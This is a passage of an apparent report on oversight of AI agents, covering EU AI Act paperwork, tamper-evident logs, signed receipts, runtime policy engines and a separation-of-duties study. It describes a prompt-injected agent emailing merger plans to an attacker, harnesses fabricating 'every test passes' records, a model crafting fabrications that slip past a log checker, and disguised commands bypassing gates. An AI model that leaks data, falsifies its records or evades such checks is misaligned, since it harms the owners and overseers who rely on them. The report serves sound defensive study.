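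At the credit company, about one in nine applicants had only one working contact channel, usually a phone number without an email address. The product required two, so these people could never enter the automated process. No agent took any action in their cases, so an action check had nothing to examine. A written assessment of who might be unable to use the product could have revealed the problem before launch.

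The other event began when the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy was still waiting for approval, so the agents continued to apply the old one and put customers through a check they no longer needed. Internal auditors noticed this, but the system's own monitoring didn't. (The paper is inconsistent about the approval step. It presents it as the cause of the delay in one place and as a remedy introduced afterwards in another.)

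Documents also give outsiders something to examine and somebody to hold responsible. A regulator can ask who accepted a risk, what tests that person had seen, and whether the tests covered the way the company now uses the agent. Under the amended Act, a company can be fined for giving the EU's AI Office incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. The possible fine makes it riskier to submit a false technical file, but it doesn't guarantee that every file is accurate.

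A system's use determines how much outside scrutiny its compliance file gets before the system goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, the Official Journal of the European Union mentions designated assessment bodies only for biometric systems. The provider of a recruitment agent normally assesses its own system, and an authority may not read the file until something has gone wrong.

The provider may also lack the facts it needs. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank, studied recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The company that builds such a system is responsible for its compliance but may not be able to find out how the supplier trained or tested the model. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. This should help, but the supplier can't share test results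 for a use it never tested.

Guda and colleagues note that US banking regulators explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI when they revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026. A bank could therefore follow the guidance fully without documenting anything about its agents.

### Complete paperwork and the same email

Suppose the company in the running example has every document in the table at the start of this section. Its policy forbids sending confidential files to outsiders. Its technical file accurately states that hidden instructions succeeded in 0.5% of tests. The company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its SOC 2 Type 2 report covering January to June lists no exceptions. In September the agent reads the vendor's document and emails the merger plans to the attacker, and the log records the call.

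All of these documents can be accurate. Managers did forbid the email, and the test result allowed for occasional failures. The certified process exists, and the audited controls worked in the first half of the year. None of this makes the mail service block the email. The policy could have stopped the email only if somebody had turned the policy into a rule for a component that the email had to pass through. The technical file could then describe that component and the tests of its coverage, which would be much better evidence that the company can keep its files from leaving.

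The documents become more useful after the leak. An investigator can use the log to find the run, the technical file to see which tools the agent had, and the assignment of responsibilities to find out who approved its access. But if the company deletes its logs after six months, the minimum retention period for a high-risk system, and learns of the leak the following May, the entry for the email will be gone.

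## What logs can prove about an agent's actions

When a customer accuses the company in the running example of leaking a file, the company's log is usually the first evidence people examine. But someone may have edited the log since, or the harness may never have recorded the email. Cryptography can reveal that the log was edited, but it can't reveal that the harness failed to record an email.

### A chain of three entries

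A hash function turns any data into a short string, its hash, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, the logger calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents joined to the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here is a log of the running example, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash |
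|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, read vendor's document | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:01, read merger plans | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 14:02, email to outside address | b940 | 2fd8 |

Suppose an administrator changes entry 2 so that the agent seems to have read a public brochure. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 51a3, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b940, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. A more careful administrator would also recalculate entry 3, giving it a new hash such as e67f. The log would then be consistent, and nobody could detect the edit from the log alone. But an auditor who had received the original final hash, 2fd8, before the edit would see that it no longer matched. The auditor needs only that one hash to detect a change to any of the three entries, and would need only one for a log of three million.

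The string protects only what came before it. If the auditor's last hash is b940, the administrator can still rewrite or delete entry 3.

A *digital signature* lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed the data and that the data hasn't changed since. If the harness signs its log, someone without its private key can't forge entries in its name. But an administrator who controls that key can sign the rewritten chain too.

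Now suppose the harness never wrote entry 3. The log has two entries, both hashes are correct, and the auditor's copy of b940 matches. The auditor can't tell from the log that an email is missing. A log has *integrity* if its entries haven't changed since the logger wrote them, and *completeness* if every relevant event has an entry. Hash chains and signatures provide evidence of integrity, but not of completeness or of whether an entry was true when the logger wrote it.

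### What a checkable claim must name

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, starts from the claim that somebody wants to check and works back to the records. "A person approves every external email" can't be checked as it stands. Before anyone looks at a record, the claim has to specify:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and that the checker can obtain them
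- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

This follows the practice of professional auditors, who ask whether suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before they accept an engagement.

In Zhao's example, the claim becomes that all emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under this policy, each such email needs a grant from the authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The relevant records are the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments.

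There are three possible verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish one violation. It is *supported* if they show that every relevant action was captured and that each one met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the checker names the missing record. Zhao invented four emails to show how this works:

| Evidence | Finding for this email |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server recorded a person's approval beforehand | meets P-7 |
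| The gateway delivered it and the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the complete grant log has no grant | violates P-7 |
| The agent's log names no grant, and the server lost its log for that hour | undecidable |
| The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three | undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the account |

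The second email alone contradicts the claim about March. The first doesn't establish the claim, because every other delivery would have to match a grant too. Reporting a violation in the third case would be wrong, since the grant may have existed and disappeared with the server's log.

### Why "never" is hard to support

If a company claims that its agent never emailed an outsider in March, one authentic record of such an email disproves the claim. Authentic records of emails to colleagues don't support it, even if there are a thousand of them, because the agent may also have sent an outsider an email that nobody recorded. Only records that the company's agent team doesn't control, and that would have shown an email to an outsider if the agent had sent one, can support the claim.

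Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories:

1. In the first history, the agent sent no email to an outsider, and the team's own log is the only record.
2. The second history is the same, except that the agent sent one such email and the team left it out of the log.
3. A checker reads the same log in both cases, so it must return the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. A checker that never returns a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable" in both.

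Signing the log, or giving its latest hash to an outsider, doesn't help the checker detect the omitted email, because an email that was never logged affects neither the signature nor the hash. If every email had to pass through a gateway with its own log, that log would contain the extra email, so the checker could tell the two histories apart. Janssen's test for records, described in the previous section, relies on the same reasoning.

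The conclusion follows from the proof's assumptions, so those deserve the most scrutiny. One is that the audited team may omit actions from its log but never records an action that the agent didn't take. Real software can write false entries. Dropping this assumption still doesn't let the log prove that the agent never took an action, because allowing more possible histories only makes a claim harder to support. It does make such a claim harder to refute. For the second email in the table, the gateway shows a delivery from a shared account, and only the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. If that log may contain false entries, the email doesn't contradict the claim unless another record identifies the agent as the sender.

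Zhao also assumes that the independent writers are accurate and outside the audited team's control. In the example, other teams at the same firm run the authorization server and the gateway. An internal auditor who suspects the agent's team can reasonably accept this assumption, but a customer who suspects the whole firm has little reason to. The gateway's log also has to be complete, so the agent must have no other way to send email.

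Finally, the proof applies only to checkers that are never wrong. An auditor who can tolerate some errors might reasonably accept weaker evidence, such as tests in which the harness recorded every action. Zhao leaves out sampling, which auditors use to handle this uncertainty, and hasn't tested the method on real records.

### Twenty-eight false records

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. They changed the function that aider, an open-source coding agent, uses to record the model's replies. The harness left out a reply in 14 runs and, in the other 14, added a paragraph that the model never wrote, which claimed that "every test passes".

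The harness calculated a hash chain over its record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs. It was bound to verify, because it covers whatever the harness writes. The result illustrates the limits of hash chains, but we could have worked it out beforehand.

Dai and colleagues created an outside log by putting a proxy between the harness and the model to record every request and reply. They separately recorded the programs the agent started and the files it changed. A program then compared the outside log with the harness's record, treating anything missing from the record as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication or a changed entry. It found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs, and raised no alarms on 28 accurate aider records.

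The harness could have written to the outside log in these 28 runs, but it didn't. The researchers repeated all of them with separate database permissions and a network whose only exit was the proxy, and got the same results.

These were easy cases, since the researchers knew what was false. A revision of the preprint includes harder tests, in which the program read one unfamiliar record at a time:

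| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, second model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Three harnesses, third model, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same model and rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes itself. Because the researchers added some of them after reading the records in the first row, the second row is better evidence. (The 52 in the last row depends on a correction to the scoring script. The original script gives 47.)

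The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with new text passed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record did, because the comparison checked only whether the agent had produced a sentence, not how many times. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round but raised a few false alarms.

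Harness logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, failed to log 37 of the 412 tool calls that the third model sent, which affected 19 of 28 runs. In most cases the model had sent several calls at once or used an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the harness refused the reply without recording the reply or the refusal. It refused at least 35 of the 37 calls, so those probably had no effect outside the harness, but the log would still mislead an investigator about what the model had attempted.

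Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records as altered, along with 5% of clean ones. Three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged all 14 that contained an invented paragraph. But it flagged only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, compared with 5 of 13 faithful records, so it could hardly detect omissions.

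An outside log of model traffic cannot reveal a false result if the harness sends the model the same false result that it writes in the record. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing the output of failing tests to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, and the traffic log showed the false pass too. The operating system's record of each program's exit code, which differs between success and failure, exposed all 11 falsifications and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

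None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Someone other than the company also has to operate the outside log, because a company that operates both logs can rewrite both. In the 84 runs of the second row, the model's provider had stored its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the outside log exactly. For the two harnesses in the last row, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

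### Receipts from the service that acted

In the running example, the mail service sees the email as it goes out and has no obvious reason to lie about it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services like this sign receipts for the actions they receive. The protocol, Sello, distinguishes the agent's *owner*, for whom it acts, from the *operator* that runs it. A call to the mail service would go like this:

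1. The agent presents its access token, which contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The service checks the token and sends or refuses the email.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and publishes it in a *transparency log*, a public log designed so that its operator can't quietly change old entries.
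5. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

An attacker who controls both the agent and its operator still can't forge a receipt or alter a published one. In the running example, the owner could prove that the mail service accepted an email with a particular hash at 14:02. The receipt holds only the hash, so the owner would also need an exact copy of the email's contents to show that it contained the merger plans.

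The scheme needs every service to issue receipts and protect its key, token issuers to include the owner's encryption key, and somebody to run the log and a trustworthy list of the services' keys. Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that they have little reason to. Computing time is probably not the obstacle, since creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, excluding the time to send it to a real log. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, or that payment systems could refuse to settle transactions without them.

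Even with wide adoption, receipts would miss some things:

- **Actions elsewhere.** If the agent acts through a service that issues no receipts, or only changes local files, the log looks the same as if it had done nothing.
- **Collusion.** A service that cooperates with the operator can sign a false receipt. Receipts from other services involved in the same task may reveal the inconsistency.
- **Replay.** A service can issue a new receipt for an old action. The owner's software discards duplicates with the same details and time, but a replay with a new timestamp can pass.
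- **Incomplete search results.** If the log holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all ten will verify. The owner can download the entire log or have services publish to several logs, but version 0.1 of Sello doesn't guarantee a complete answer.

Receipts can therefore disprove the claim that the agent never emailed an outsider. They support the claim only if every service that could have sent such an email issues receipts and the owner finds them all.

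### Publishing the latest hash

Sello changes who writes the record. With *anchoring*, the agent's operator still writes it, but others hold the latest hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that publishes hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

The recorder adds each action to a hash chain and collects the actions into batches of, say, 100. It then hashes the entries of a batch in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the *Merkle root*, remains. To prove that one action belongs to the batch, the operator needs to reveal only that action and about seven other hashes, not the other 99 actions. The recorder combines each root with the previous batch's result:

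Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t. Only Rₜ and a reference to the previous value go on the blockchain, so the actions themselves stay private.

Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Checking the hash chain alone revealed nine of the edits but missed the one to the last event, which has no later event to expose the change. The researchers evidently didn't recalculate the later hashes, since a fully recalculated chain would have passed every time. Comparing the events with the stored Merkle batches revealed all ten edits.

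The tests also included *forks*, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different auditor. Both versions are internally consistent, so checking the chain and the Merkle batches revealed none of the ten forks, while comparison with the published hashes revealed them all.

Publishing less often is cheaper but gives an attacker more time. With one event per second and batches of 100, an attacker who takes over the machine can rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished history. The researchers estimate that publishing 100,000 events this way would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main network, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

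A blockchain isn't the only place to put the hash:

| Who receives the latest hash | Whom or what a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company | The company |
| The other party, in a signed message | The holder of the signing key |
| A transparency log | The log's operator |
| A timestamping authority | The authority |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain stays available and doesn't change old entries |

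Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten good enough for internal audits. They recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on anyone to trust, but they didn't test the alternatives. The company still has to produce the log. If it loses or withholds the entries, the published hash shows only that some log existed.

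The recorder is explicitly not designed to capture every action. An action that never reaches it is also missing from the blockchain, so a published hash is no better evidence than a private one that the agent never did X.

### What a monitor's decision record proves

A monitor that checks actions before they run can record each decision. The Flight Recorder's format has fields for the proposed action, the rules that evaluated it, their verdict and the policy version. For the running example, a record might look like this:

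```
request   send_email, to=ann@company.com.attacker.net, body hash=41ab
policy    email-rules, version 7
facts     recipient_is_internal=true
verdict   allow
signed    monitor key 3
```

If only the monitor can use this key and the monitor works correctly, the record proves that version 7 of the email rules returned "allow" on this request, given these facts. If the rules are an ordinary program, an auditor can run version 7 again on the same request and facts and should get the same verdict. A model judge may return a different verdict on a second run.

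The record doesn't prove that the email was harmless. The record is authentic and the monitor applied its rule correctly, but the email leaked the merger plans to an attacker whose address matched the faulty `company.com` pattern described earlier.

A record that the monitor approved an email doesn't prove that the email went out, because the mail service may have failed afterwards. It also doesn't prove that the harness sent the same text the monitor approved. A record of a denial doesn't prove that the email's contents stayed inside the company, since the agent may have sent them by a route the monitor doesn't check. Decision records can't show that nothing else happened, however many there are.

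The value of a signed record also depends on who signs it. Figuera describes a draft internet standard for signed decision receipts. Its reference software sits between the agent and its tools and signs on behalf of whoever operates the software, so a customer who distrusts that operator gains little from the signature.

A log described as complete may cover only the actions that were permitted. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program for personal computers that checks and logs the actions agents submit to it. PunkGo logs every permitted action, provided the agent has enough of its resource budget left. In a test with 20 actions, it logged the 15 permitted ones and left no entry for the 5 it refused, so an investigator couldn't learn from the log that the agent had tried them. Zhang argues that each attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, which discourages probing,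 but in the sequence the paper describes, PunkGo refuses a forbidden action before it deducts anything from the budget.

An agent runs programs outside PunkGo and afterwards reports hashes of their inputs and outputs. PunkGo checks only the format of these hashes, not whether they match the actual inputs and outputs. Zhang also excludes attackers with full control of the computer, who could edit the stored log and rebuild its hashes. The owner of a personal computer usually has that control, so the log may be useful evidence to the owner, but somebody who distrusts the owner shouldn't rely on it alone.

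A monitor's decision records are much stronger evidence when an auditor can compare them with a record that someone else keeps. If the mail gateway logs the recipient and a hash of every outgoing email, each email from the agent should match one "allow" decision from the monitor. A different hash would show that something changed the email after the check, and a missing decision would show that the email bypassed the monitor.

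## Whether one tool can do all three

A monitor that logs its own decisions already does two jobs, and a vendor can add a content filter and a compliance report to the same package. Whether the result is one tool that does all three depends on what "one tool" means:

- **One product.** A company buys a single package with a filter, an enforcement component and software that produces compliance evidence.
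- **One checkpoint.** Every action passes a single point, where the tool scores text, applies rules and writes records.
- **One mechanism.** A single way of deciding gives all three guarantees.

No single mechanism can do all three, because the guarantees are of different kinds. A fixed rule can't judge meaning, a model judge's reliability is known only as a measured rate, and neither can show that the company tested its agent before launch. A single product can combine all three, and vendors already sell one. The dispute is over whether a single checkpoint can do all three.

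### Products that contain all three

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a set of seven open-source packages. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), its policy engine intercepts every action before it runs and nearly always decides in under a tenth of a millisecond. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a commercial product with a similar range:

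| Function | Microsoft's toolkit | Arcjet |
|---|---|---|
| Judge text | A classifier that estimates what an action is meant to achieve | Detection of prompt injection and personal data |
| Block actions | Rules in Cedar and other policy languages | Rules on email recipients, refund amounts and web addresses |
| Produce evidence | Compliance grades, with a mapping to the AI Act, SOC 2 and HIPAA, a US health-privacy law | Linked traces of actions, inputs and policy decisions |

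These are the vendors' own descriptions, and neither announcement reports an independent test.

Microsoft makes more modest claims in its technical documentation. *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as enforcement infrastructure, not a "turnkey compliance solution". It recommends using the toolkit as one of four layers, with a separate content filter above it, checks in the application below it, and containers and network restrictions at the bottom.

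The two documents also give different impressions of how well the toolkit handles attacks. The launch post describes the classifier as a defence against goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. The limitations page states that the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning. Both may be true if the classifier examines only proposed actions, but a buyer who read only the launch post would probably expect broader protection.

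A built-in legal mapping can also go out of date. The launch post gives August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's high-risk duties, but legislators have since postponed them.

Arcjet's product gives the application a decision before the action runs, and the application must then stop the action or ask a person. If a developer ignores the decision, the action goes ahead. Arcjet can also collect activity from a company's existing monitoring software without changing the agent's code, but it enforces policies through integrations with agent frameworks. An agent could therefore appear in the inventory without any policy applying to it.

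A company can reasonably want one supplier, one policy format and one dashboard. A product that combines these still contains several mechanisms, each with its own assumptions, and packaging the mechanisms together doesn't make any of them more reliable.

### The argument for one checkpoint

The argument that a single checkpoint can serve all three functions has three premises:

1. Filtering, enforcement and documentation all need the same event, which is a proposed action in its context.
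2. One point in the system can see every such event.
3. A component at that point can score text, apply rules and write records that people can rely on.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, develop this position in detail. They describe a policy engine that evaluates every proposed action before it runs. Each policy is a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s is the proposed action, and Σ contains facts shared across the company's agents, such as which of them have seen restricted data. The output is the probability that the action violates the policy.

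Ordinary access control is a special case of a policy. It uses the agent's identity and the type of action, ignores the path, and always returns 0 or 1. A rule like "no outside email after opening a confidential file" also uses the path. A content filter or model judge can run as a step on the path, and later policies can use its result. For instance, one of the paper's policies refuses access to personal data unless a step that checks for such data has already run. An instruction in the prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes a bad action less likely but doesn't evaluate it.

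In the running example, suppose the merger plans have a sensitivity of 4 on a scale that ends at 5. One of the paper's policies scores any outside email by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, so the email to the attacker gets 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The engine combines the scores of all its policies into

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If one other policy returns 0.1, the total is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. Depending on the company's thresholds, the engine allows the email, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it.

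The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Small scores also accumulate, so twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, and the engine might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the lack of calibrated scores as the central open problem. In the implementation they discuss, the scores reflect how serious a concern is rather than measured violation rates.

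Kaptein and colleagues call the audit trail "a natural byproduct" of evaluation because the engine already has the data to be logged. For each step, it can store the path, proposed action, score, decision and policy version. The policies are deterministic, so an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce each score. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the log addresses the AI Act's logging duty and provides technical documentation of how the agent operates, and that pausing for a person's approval implements human oversight.

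This design is coherent, but the paper contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops such an engine. Agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step. The paper claims guarantees only for systems where no action can run without this call, not for systems where an agent may skip it. Whether agents can skip the call to Kyvvu's engine would depend on how a customer connects it.

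### Facts that no action contains

Filtering, enforcement and operational logs all need the same event, but much of the technical file does not. For instance, the biased recruitment agent described earlier could pass every runtime check.

A runtime engine can do only part of risk management. In the framework by Kaptein and colleagues, a company sets a budget B for policy violations, and B = 0.1 means it tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment. The engine can monitor whether the company stays within the budget, but its log can't show why 0.1 is acceptable for an agent that handles medical records, or who considered the alternatives. Kaptein and colleagues concede that a framework can't supply the budget or show that it suits the company's risks.

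The engine also runs checks before an agent starts, and it can refuse to run one that has no registered purpose, risk class or owner. This enforces a documentation requirement, but it only establishes that somebody filled in the fields, so an agent whose registered purpose is "general assistance" would pass.

A fingerprint check is more useful because it can connect test results to the software actually running, which a technical file alone can't do. When a company registers an agent, the engine stores a hash of the agent's definition, including its prompt and tools. If someone later adds a tool, the hash changes and the engine won't start the agent until the company registers the new version.

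The fingerprint has to cover the safeguards as well as the agent. According to Zhao, a company that claims to run the agent it documented needs run records that identify the model, the tool descriptions and the version of every control, such as an approval step. Official templates don't yet help much. NIST's July 2026 draft on AI documentation covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval step.

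A checkpoint can therefore supply operational evidence and tie existing documents to a particular version, but people still have to make the assessments in those documents.

### One position for every action

A checkpoint needs to cover every action and have enough information to assess it. Toyoda and colleagues found that no single position offers both wide coverage and detailed information about what an agent is doing. Kaptein and colleagues accept that an agent able to run code can bypass their engine, and they rely on the underlying infrastructure to prevent this.

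A vendor could combine positions by selling a harness check and a kernel monitor as one product, with one policy file and one log. The product would still have two checkpoints, and a guarantee about the whole system would depend on both of them and on how they work together.

The other response is to give the agent fewer ways to act. The agent in the running example only reads files and sends email. If it has no shell, can't run code, and can reach the file and mail services only through a gateway, then every relevant action passes through that gateway and the premise is true. The premise is much harder to satisfy for a coding agent, whose work is mostly running programs.

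A checkpoint in the right place may still lack context. Microsoft describes its policy engine as stateless, meaning it stores nothing between decisions, which makes it easy to run many copies. But the engine can't take into account that an agent opened a confidential file earlier unless another component supplies that fact. The toolkit's limitations page gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post to Slack. The agent could post the customer list in a public channel, because the toolkit evaluates the two actions separately. Microsoft was developing policies for sequences of actions, so this gap may since have narrowed.

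Kaptein and colleagues keep a few running values for each task instead of storing the whole path, such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved anything and the number of steps. These values are enough for their example policies, but more specific rules need more memory. For example, knowing that a person has approved something isn't enough to check that they approved this recipient and this attachment.

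### A tool as evidence about itself

A component at the checkpoint can write records, but as the previous section explained, a log kept by the audited party can't support the claim that nothing else happened. A bundled tool adds another problem, because a fault in its enforcement may also affect its records of that enforcement.

Microsoft's limitations page gives the example of a developer who connects the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load any policy files. The engine then allows every action by default, while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". But if an error occurs while the engine evaluates a policy, the toolkit denies the action. Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies any action that isn't explicitly permitted, and provides a command that detects permissive defaults.

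Combining the functions in one tool also makes them more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter, an enforcement component and a log are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down together one millionth of the time (0.01³ = 0.000001). If they all depend on a process that fails 0.1% of the time, they are down together about a thousand times as often. Even a rare shared fault can easily account for most simultaneous failures.

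If the company uses separate components and each is again down 1% of the time, at least one of the three is down about 3% of the time. Stopping the agent whenever that happens would lose the company about 3% of the agent's working time. Kaptein and colleagues call their engine a single point of failure and recommend backup copies, monitoring and a default that blocks actions when the engine doesn't respond. These measures deal with an engine that stops, but not with a compromised engine that keeps running and approves forbidden actions, a risk the paper also mentions.

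A single tool's log can be stored outside the tool, which protects entries from later edits. But like the published hashes described earlier, external storage can't reveal missing or false entries.

An independent record, such as the mail gateway's log described earlier, is better evidence. Zhao recommends guidance under which companies would name a separate source for this second record for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. The second record should contain only the fields needed for the comparison, because it creates another copy of potentially private information. This works well with a bundled tool, but the tool hasn't proved its own performance, because the evidence comes from two parties.

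A compliance report written by a language model wouldn't replace the second record. Dai and colleagues had three models read records of agent runs and label the evidence they cited. The share of citations that the models labeled as supported by something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found. A report written this way could easily look better supported than it is.

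### A test of separated duties

Accountants have long kept the person who requests a payment apart from the person who approves it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applied this principle to an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. The design has four roles:

- a planner proposes an action
- a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a person
- an executor checks the approval again and runs the action
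- an auditor reviews the log on a schedule

An approval covers only the exact file contents that the gate examined, and the executor accepts it only once.

Jing tested the design on 313 cases. They included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command, 117 of which could actually run. Eight configurations added safeguards step by step. The main results for the disguised commands and ordinary tasks were:

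| Configuration | Disguised attacks succeed | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, file checked again before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a gate and the sandbox. The study doesn't measure how much separating the roles contributed, because the step from the gate to all four roles changed several things at once and no configuration merged the roles while keeping the same checks. It does show that a rule-based gate leaves many gaps that a lower layer can close, such as unusual ways of writing a file path.

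The 7.7% also needs care, because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, and of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The simulation had also predicted five successes among the 94, but none were the commands that took effect, so the agreement between the two rates is partly luck. The results table also gives a "false allow" rate of 23.0% for the final configuration, apparently for the openly dangerous operations. This rate counts every request for a person's approval as if the agent had approved it, so a deployment with attentive reviewers might do better.

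The gate blocked none of the 54 ordinary tasks, but the sandbox blocked six because they wrote to a temporary folder that the gate allowed and the sandbox protected. A single configuration shared by both would probably have prevented this conflict, which is a fair argument for buying them as one product.

The log had problems that a hash chain would not have fixed. It lost 9.7% of records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.3% when eight did. A lock that let only one process write at a time prevented the losses in the tests but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Jing also changed the search method, which cut the time to find a new approval in a 50,000-line log from 164 milliseconds to 0.8. A vendor's figure for the speed of policy decisions doesn't include the time spent writing to and searching a log.

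Approvals were also weaker than the design suggested. At first the executor checked only a description of the approved action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then change its contents. In a live test, two of seven such changes deleted a decoy file. Checking the file again raised the share of blocked changes from 61.3% to 90.3% in the benchmark. An earlier version also blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

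Jing found four defects by running attacks and none by reviewing the design. One defect made two kinds of request fail every time. The system treated each failure as a denial, so the defect looked like stricter security in the overall results.

The separation also depended on the sandbox. In one test without it, two commands reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file. Components such as the gate and the auditor aren't independent if one attacker can reach them all. A single researcher ran the study on one Windows computer, so its percentages may not carry over to other systems, but the defects are ordinary enough that other developers should look for them.

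Jing also tested the opposite arrangement, in which a language model decides for itself whether to act. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were told to get approval before doing anything dangerous. They permitted 90%, 95% and 100% of 59 disguised attacks, respectively. The sample differs from the one in the table, and the figures count a request for confirmation as permission, so they exaggerate how often the models would act under real supervision. They still illustrate why a model's request for approval should go to someone other than the model.

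### Six actions and four safeguards

The table below compares the safeguards on six actions. The filter scans incoming text and outgoing messages, and the harness blocks whatever the filter flags. The access rule limits identities, destinations and amounts. The flow rule stops an email to an outside address if it depends on both untrusted text and a secret. Documentation includes the technical file and the log that the harness writes.

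| Action | Filter | Access rule | Flow rule | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected email with the merger plans | Prevented if it flags the hidden line or the plans | Missed if the agent may read the file and email anyone | Prevented if every email passes the check and the labels are right | Recorded if the log covers email |
| The same secret, paraphrased | Missed if it relies on known wording; a model may flag it | Missed if the agent may read the file and email anyone | Prevented if the label follows the data into the new text | Recorded, but recognisable as a leak only if the log includes the data's origin |
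| Permitted but mistaken refund | Missed if the request looks normal | Missed if the amount is within the limit | Missed, because no secret leaves | Recorded; detected if somebody compares it with the order |
| Script that opens its own connection | Missed if it scans only messages | Prevented if the network blocks unlisted addresses | Missed if it follows only tool calls | Missed by the harness's log; recorded if the network keeps one |
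| Email under an expired approval | Missed, because the text is unchanged | Prevented if the service checks the expiry time | Missed if the rule considers only data | Recorded; detected if the log includes the expiry time |
| Injected email after somebody switched off the documented rules | Prevented if it runs separately and flags the text | Missed, because it is off | Missed, because it is off | Recorded at most; detected if somebody checks which rules were active |

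Every filter has an error rate, so it can miss an attack. The flow rule can prevent a leak without recognising the attack. If a company can tolerate having some work blocked, the flow rule is the best single safeguard for the two leaks, but it does little to prevent most of the other actions.

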